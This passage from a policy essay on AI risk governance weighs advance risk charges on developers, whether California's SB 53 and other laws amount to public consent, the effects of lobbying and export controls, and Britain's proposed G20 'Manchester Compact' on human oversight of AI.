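Only a charge paid in advance would make a developer pay for the risk it creates before a disaster happens. If a project added a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, the charge would be $5 billion. The developer could pay this while still solvent, and would save money by making the project safer. But the charge depends on the same uncertain probability as the cap. Halving the estimate would halve the charge, so every developer would have an incentive to argue that its models were safe.

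A charge or full liability would also leave developers competing for the prize. A limit on every developer would weaken both causes of excessive speed, but it would not compensate anyone for the remaining risk.

### Whether a legislature's vote gives consent

A defender of the developers could say that the public has already consented collectively through its representatives. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 and its Assembly by 59 to 7, according to PolicyRisk. The legislators also knew about the dangers, because the bill mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

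SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about the risk, but it does not authorize them to create any particular amount of it. The absence of a ban is also weak evidence of consent, because a bill can fail for many reasons. In 2024, for example, both houses passed the stricter SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

A law would come closer to public consent if it specified what developers may do, how much risk is acceptable and who can stop them. AB 1 would specify the last of these. If an office could suspend a model and chose not to, people could reasonably treat that as a decision made on their behalf. At the moment, a developer can usually proceed without anyone making such a decision.

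Lobbying weakens the argument further. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Late amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. Yet most Americans polled a year later wanted independent safety standards.

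A law can be legitimate even if companies lobbied over it. Labor groups, safety organizations and Anthropic supported SB 53, while business groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, but many of those people work for AI companies or later join them. *Trust but Verify* has one contributor who now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives the incident reports. This doesn't prove that their advice was biased, but few experts work for the public.

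Executive discretion is a larger problem for federal controls. Congress passed the main export control law in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and has never voted on using it to approve AI models. Americans elected the president who directs these controls, but they can't judge how he uses them if the criteria remain secret.

Even a perfect American law would give most of the people at risk no say. Californians are about 0.5% of the world's population. Europeans have some influence over American companies because those companies want to sell to 450 million fairly rich customers. Kenya could pass the same rules as the EU, but a developer would lose very little by leaving the Kenyan market.

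### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement that could include more of these people. On November 30, 2026, he called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

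The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it. The European Union and the African Union are also members, so the G20 represents nearly four fifths of the world's population. Kenya would be represented through the African Union, but Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people, would not be represented at all.

Some of these governments do not hold free elections. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, so either the United States or China could block the compact, or sign it and ignore it. To win both signatures, Britain may have to accept wording so general that no developer would need to change its plans.

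None of the four subjects includes a limit on the pace of development, though independent checks could provide the inspections that a later limit would need. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. If the G20 talks take years, Britain could be without a binding AI law of its own for that long.
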